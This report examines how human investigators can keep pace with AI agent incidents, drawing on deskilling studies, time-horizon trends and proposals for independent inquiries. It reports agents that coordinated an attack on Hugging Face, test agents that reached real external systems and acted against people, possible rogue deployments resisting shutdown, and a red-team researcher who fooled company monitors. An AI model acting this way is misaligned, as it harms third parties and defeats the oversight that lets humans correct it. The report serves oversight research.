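The argument applies closely to investigators. A model could probably solve a case like the one at the invented bookshop, where an outdated wiki page led an agent to delete the wrong database, but such cases are also ideal for beginners. If models handle them all, people will mostly get the cases with missing logs, falsified transcripts or conflicting AI analyses, and will have less experience to draw on. Bainbridge's paper offers an argument but no measurements, so estimating the size of the problem requires newer evidence.

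### Do experts lose skill when they use AI?

The best-known study is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the AI, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Sánchez reports that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

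*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections to the study. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, although a real loss of skill should have lowered both.

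A newer Norwegian trial found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they used AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. They counted procedures in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
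|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first period and the last. The inexperienced doctors were gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Several of them also did fewer than 30 procedures in the last period. The experienced doctors did no better with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

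The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. Both results are also compatible with a modest loss. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of a detection after AI was introduced with the odds before, was 0.69 in Poland, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, it was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12.

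These results apply only loosely to investigators. A colonoscopy requires sustained visual attention, which could lapse quickly when a machine is usually scanning too. Investigators mostly reason from records, and that skill may fade more slowly. But they have far fewer cases than an endoscopist, so each case they give to a model removes a larger share of their practice.

### Do beginners still learn when they use AI?

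The evidence of harm is stronger for people who are still learning, because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an Anthropic experiment in which 52 programmers completed two short tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Half could use an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz without it.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (about 0.74 standard deviations) and was not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which are the closest to an investigator's work. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because it ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone.

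Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who repeatedly asked it to find or check for errors averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. The groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the second group may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

The experiment can't show whether the gap lasts, because participants had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and took the quiz immediately afterwards. The assistant was a chatbot running on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect that people would learn even less with an agent, because they wouldn't have to work out what to ask.

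Other studies mostly point the same way:

- Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. People did better with AI, but once it was gone they did worse than those who had never had it and were more likely to give up. The sessions were brief and the tests immediate.
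- *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. The weaker solvers may have been likelier to ask. Performance with AI overstated what people could later do alone, which is a good reason for instructors to test trainees without it.
- In *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), researchers followed 10,419 users of a programming contest site from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use went with slower improvement, but not among users on the rosters of two elite competitions. The researchers think such competitions select people who use AI to add to their practice instead of replacing it.

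*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises the study closest to an investigator's job, a four-week experiment on checking claims. People were more accurate while they had AI help, but their accuracy before getting help in each session did not detectably improve. Their accuracy on new claims immediately after using AI declined over the weeks. The study did not follow a group without AI over the same period, so boredom or harder material could also explain the decline.

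Although none of these experiments involved agent incidents, they give employers a good reason to be more careful with trainees than with experienced staff. An expert may notice losing a skill, but a trainee who never acquired it has nothing to compare with.

### Ways to keep the skill

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a conceptual paper on medical training, argues that the most direct remedy for lost practice is to restore it. An investigator could regularly solve a case without AI, using a few hundred events instead of tens of thousands. The programming experiment supports this indirectly, since the people who struggled with errors themselves learned more. However, none of these studies tested whether occasional unaided cases preserve an expert's skill, or how often people would need them. Someone also has to supervise the sessions. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants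 who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in a second pilot after stricter warnings.

Investigators can also commit to their own view before they see the AI's. Sánchez proposes this for doctors but does not cite a trial of it. It should reduce automation bias, but it could make people cling to their first idea. In one randomised trial, 50 doctors scored 76% on difficult cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, though the trial did not test this. Writing a list of possible explanations with probabilities, as recommended earlier for trainees, should reduce this risk.

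An instructor can also use the list on cases with planted faults to see how a trainee responds to the model's answers. Suppose the model is wrong in six of 20 cases. If the trainee was right about four of those six before seeing the model's answer but only one afterwards, the trainee is deferring too much. If the trainee also rejects many of the model's correct answers, the problem is poor judgement about when to trust it, and a general warning to be sceptical won't help.

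Another safeguard is to have people edit, approve or reject the agent's findings one at a time before they enter the case record, as participants did in SANS's Melbourne workshop. This leaves a record of who accepted what, but SANS's description gives no results. The evidence on approval fatigue suggests that people will start clicking through the findings if there are many. Requiring reviewers to enter the location of the supporting log entry would make clicking through harder. Reviewers also see only what the agent reported, so they still need to search for what it missed.

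Feedback on how people use AI is the countermeasure with the best direct evidence. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 704 people practised fractions with an AI assistant and then took a test without help. The assistant gave only guidance unless someone explicitly asked for the answer. Between exercises, some participants saw how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning. This feedback roughly halved their odds of asking for complete answers and made their odds of success on the test 1.51 times as high, which would raise the score of someone who would otherwise get 50% right to about 60%. Giving more points for answers that people had worked out themselves made no detectable difference.

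Fractions are much simpler than investigations, and the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit lasts. But similar feedback would be easy to add to an investigation tool. After each case, the tool could show how many explanations the investigator wrote before asking the model, and how many of the model's findings they checked against the original record.

A company about to introduce an AI analysis tool could also measure how it affects its own staff's skills. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes giving such a tool to teams at different times, in random order, and testing everyone periodically without it. If each team's unaided scores fall soon after it gets the tool, regardless of when that happens, the tool is the likely cause. The company could then give randomly chosen teams extra practice without the tool and see whether their scores recover.

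## Whether human skill can keep pace with agents

Investigators can fall behind even if they lose none of their skill, because the work is growing. Incidents can leave more records, arise from longer tasks, involve more agents and concern work that fewer people understand. Extra staff and better tools help much more with some of these changes than with others.

### How fast the workload grows

Volume is the easiest to calculate. The table estimates how long one person would need to go through records like those of 2026, reading 250 words a minute and working 2,000 hours a year. The lengths and times in the middle column are assumptions.

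| Records | Assumption | Time for one person |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300 transcripts from the July 2026 case | 100,000 words each | 8,667 hours, or 4.3 working years |
| The same transcripts | 1 million words each | 86,667 hours, or 43 working years |
| 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board | 30 seconds each | 583 hours, or 15 working weeks |
| 141,006 test runs at Anthropic | 1 minute each | 2,350 hours, or 14 months |

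Many of the 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long, so an estimate of 100,000 words each is probably too low. Even at that length, Wijk and colleagues would have needed about 180 readers to read them all in six eight-hour days.

The last row comes from a review Anthropic published in July 2026. According to TechFeed, the company checked 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three cases, across six runs, in which Claude models had reached other organisations' live systems. The prompt described the test environment as a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup error had left internet access open. Someone who read 1,000 of these runs, chosen at random, would have about a 4% chance of opening at least one of the six.

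The length of the tasks that models can complete is also growing quickly. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). Public models now reach up to 27 hours, which is just over three working days. Another year at this rate would take them to nearly seven working weeks.

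The growth rate seems fairly solid for the tasks METR uses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change would put growth between eightfold and thirteenfold a year. The horizons themselves are less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3.

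It is less clear that the trend describes ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with internal figures from two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart predicts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work and that agents do worse on messier ones. Incidents happen in messy systems, so investigators may face slower growth than tenfold.

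A time horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent runs or how much it writes. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and a task ten times as long doesn't necessarily leave a transcript ten times as long. Investigating a long task requires context. METR doesn't count a search through ten million words as a long task, because many people could share it. Its typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before. A team investigating such a run therefore can't divide it into ten parts, review each separately and combine the findings.

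With more agents, the investigator also has to work out which agents influenced which others. Doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, and the 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face could have formed about 245,000. Most pairs never exchange anything directly, so the workload grows more slowly, but the investigator still has to find out which ones did. In a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader worried that no single transcript would reveal that agents were cooperating. The employee handling alerts might be responsible for hundreds or thousands of agents and would see only summaries of summaries. This prediction is plausible, given that the outside investigators of the July case mistook one of the leading agents for a stage of a project.

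The work is also difficult. The agents in July used flaws that the software's developer had not known about. An investigator needs to understand such a flaw well enough to judge whether it explains the records, but doesn't need to be able to find it. People who can do this are scarce and expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. Instructors who want practice cases at this level, with human solutions to score against, would face similar costs.

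### Training takes longer than a model generation

Investigating agents is too new a job for anyone to know how long it takes to learn. The people METR hires to time its tasks offer a rough guide. They are skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' experience in their field. A good recruit might need as much before starting on agent incidents.

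The next table shows how much task length would grow during training of different lengths. The right-hand column assumes a doubling time of one year, as a deliberately slow case.

| Length of training | Growth at METR's rate | Growth in the slow case |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 1 year | 10-fold | 2-fold |
| 18 months | 32-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 5 years | About 100,000-fold | 32-fold |

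The 100,000-fold figure is not a reliable forecast, because few trends last that long. But even in the slow case, by the time someone starting a five-year career path today finished it, agents would be doing tasks 32 times as long as today's.

Some skills go out of date more slowly. Investigators reconcile two clocks the same way whether the agent's task took three hours or three weeks. A trainee's sense of what agents can do goes out of date much faster, and it determines what they look for. Someone who had only seen agents work alone would have been unlikely to start the July investigation by looking for a thousand of them working together. This favours short courses with frequent refreshers over one long qualification.

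### The case that people cannot keep up

People read no faster than they did a decade ago, and a company can start a thousand new agents far more quickly than it can train one investigator. If records grow tenfold while the team stays the same size, a team that used to read 10% of them will read 1%. It will then depend on AI models to choose that 1%, and it can't tell from what it reads how much the models have missed. The records may also become less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models' visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable record. Investigators may lose skill too, as models do the work they used to practise on.

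Much of this has already happened. The outside team in July relied on AI to read most of its evidence, and the model that did most of the reading had also taken part in the attack. Another reader in the LessWrong discussion concluded that "we are incredibly dependent on the AIs to investigate" and asked what would happen if those AIs became misaligned. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026) says that progress has outpaced several practices used to oversee the most advanced systems.

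The argument that human skill can't keep pace with agents is weaker if it assumes people have to read most of the records to understand an incident. A clean random sample of 300 labels estimates a model's error rate as well for 20 million events as for 20,000, so some checking takes the same effort however large the incident is. But even a 1% error rate would mean 200,000 wrong labels among 20 million, so investigators still need targeted searches, which depend on a person's idea of what might have happened.

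### Stopping an agent without understanding it

An overseer can stop an agent long before anyone can explain its behavior, so people can fall behind on explanations without necessarily losing control. The best support for this comes from a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) reports that agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so the finding may already be out of date.

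In July OpenAI stopped the agents, but only after they had done most of their damage. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm is in addition to that. On the busiest day of the attack, the agents averaged about 320 recorded actions an hour, so at that rate they could take a few hundred actions even if a team met both deadlines. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it pages don't respond.

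Restarting agents safely takes much more understanding than stopping them. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July without having established why supposedly isolated agents were cooperating, and agents were back on the internet the next day. AISI was more cautious after its own incident. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), agents with internet access went beyond their task during a cyber test and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations until it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and rethought how it designs the tests. It reported the incident in August and announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its evaluation work.

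A research institute can pause an agent for several weeks, but a company whose customers rely on one will be under pressure to restart it within hours, even if nobody has explained the failure. Stopping the agent first is therefore a good way to give investigators time, but it doesn't replace them.

### Sharing the work with specialists and AI

Specialists help most where a team can divide the work. One person can read the network logs while another studies the agents' messages and a third works out how a software flaw operates. In the auditing game with sabotaged research projects, three people writing separate short reports found more of the sabotage between them than one person writing a long report, provided the group could recognise its best guesses. Specialisation also makes investigations less difficult, because nobody has to master every field.

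A larger team of specialists helps less with a long task whose steps depend on one another, and it creates more places where a warning can get lost. OpenAI's responders knew in June that agents were using a message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know in early July. The team also needs at least one person who follows the whole case, and that person's capacity doesn't grow with the team.

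AI readers can handle more material than any human team, but they leave people with a lot to check. In the July case, the AI analysts saved the team years of reading but wrote well over a thousand pages of their own. One person could read a thousand pages in about 33 hours, assuming 500 words a page. If checking each page against the transcripts took half an hour, a team of three would need 500 hours of work, or about four weeks, and the July team had six days.

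AI may also be weakest at judgement, the part of the work that matters most. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's latest tests included tasks that need judgement. METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether an agent's conduct was deceptive, or which of several contributing factors mattered most, is more like these tasks than like a coding problem that a computer can mark, though neither task is an investigation. For now, it makes sense to let models answer questions such as "which agents used this password?" and to have people examine any answer about motives.

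### Building systems that leave better evidence

Some of the hardest work in July was hard only because of how the systems kept records. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same login for its package store, and investigators can't tell which agent did what from a log that records only a shared login. The outside team also had to estimate when individual actions happened. Giving each agent its own login and each action a reliable timestamp would save investigators work in every future case, however many agents are involved.

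Extra records take time to read, so more logging isn't always better. The most useful records, such as a list of every account an agent created, let an investigator skip reading. Records also have to be out of the agents' reach. METR argued in October 2026 that, as AI systems start to cover up misbehaviour, companies should treat the tools that record it as security-critical infrastructure.

Tests suggest that companies' existing monitors still need improvement. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so a model that has to plan in writing would have great difficulty evading them. In October, METR announced that two outside testers had found several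 new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, also after three weeks. These weaknesses can be fixed without people having to read faster. Better evidence is probably the most promising reply to the pessimistic argument, but it only helps with incidents that happen after the company starts collecting it.

### OpenAI's plan to centralise incident response

OpenAI's reforms are mostly about who has to be told and who may decide. It is adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan, with four main parts:

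| Planned change | Problem in 2026 that it might have prevented |
|---|---|
| Severity levels that say which behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents | A team noticed the message board in May, but OpenAI does not say whom it told |
| One route for escalating whatever monitors or employees detect | Leaders did not know in early July what responders had learned in June |
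| A list of the teams that must take part in each response | Security staff may have had to judge behaviour that alignment specialists would have recognised |
| Clear rights to pause activity, isolate systems, notify those affected and approve a restart | On-call staff advised in June that the test did not need to stop, and the tests resumed in July with the agents' cooperation unexplained |

The company also plans more decoys that reveal an intruder, and it intends to monitor the reasoning of every model connected to tools.

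These changes address the lack of information and authority that caused many of the delays in July. They should also let responders do more with the skill they have, since clear rules leave fewer judgements to make under pressure. But the published plan includes no training or drills for responders. Someone who is allowed to halt an evaluation but has never done so may still be slow at two in the morning. OpenAI has not reported how the new process performs, and its reviewers were an internal group of safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI foundation's board.

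### Independent investigations

A company's own response team, however good, can't settle questions about that company's mistakes. On 28 July 2026 METR proposed that AI companies log agent incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish what happened, including which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. It also wants them to examine causes, such as whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, and to assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

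To answer these questions, investigators would need to run every model involved, obtain complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR would also like them to be able to retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. The outside team in July got many of the transcripts, but it couldn't run the main model, and the role of training was outside its scope.

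METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it suggests starting with narrower ones to establish basic facts. Staffing would limit the number of full investigations. METR's survey of AI companies had documented 44 incidents by May 2026, and investigating them all would take 22 person-years if three people spent two months on each. A body that investigated cases like these would still solve a training problem, because its staff would see far more incidents than investigators at any one company. If ten investigators worked in pairs on 44 cases, each would work on about nine.

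So far, such investigations depend on the companies' consent. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has formally invited METR to investigate its own agents' incidents, according to TechFeed. But an invitation can come with conditions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that important evidence was missing. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help competitors. That concern is legitimate, but readers can't check conclusions that rest on the redacted evidence.

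American politicians have begun to press OpenAI for more information. A senator's letter published by Capitol Releases (2026) asked whether the company had restricted the outside team's access to information. midian182's TechSpot article *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that another senator, Josh Hawley, opened a separate inquiry and sent OpenAI 16 questions. Senators who ask about a transcript need someone with the skill to read it.

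#### The model of air-accident bodies

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argued that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation the way OpenAI limited this one. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the comparison in support of an AI regulator that could force companies to hand over evidence. One reader in the LessWrong discussion similarly asked for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents.

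The NTSB can subpoena documents and witnesses. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the investigator in charge of an air accident must have unhampered access to the wreckage and all relevant material, including the flight recorders. The investigation's sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Manufacturers and airlines take part because they know the aircraft best, but the NTSB runs the investigation and decides on the probable cause. It can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations. An AI equivalent would also need the developer's engineers to take part, without letting the developer control the scope or the final report.

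Air-accident investigators usually arrive with years of experience as pilots or engineers. Guidelines from the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization recommend introductory training, then work alongside experienced investigators, then a basic course and later an advanced one. Much of this training would transfer to agent incidents, especially the supervised casework. The main obstacle is that few people are experienced enough to supervise, so a body investigating AI incidents would probably have to begin with experts in computer forensics and model training who teach one another.

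Timing is a bigger difference. Annex 13 calls for a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within 12 months if possible. Aircraft of the same type fly for decades, so a finding that takes a year can still prevent many accidents. An AI developer may have replaced the model several times by then, and at METR's rate the latest one would handle tasks ten times as long. An AI investigation body would therefore have to publish its early findings within weeks, while the model is still in use. It would keep the full inquiry for causes that are likely to outlast the model, such as a flaw in how a company trains its models.
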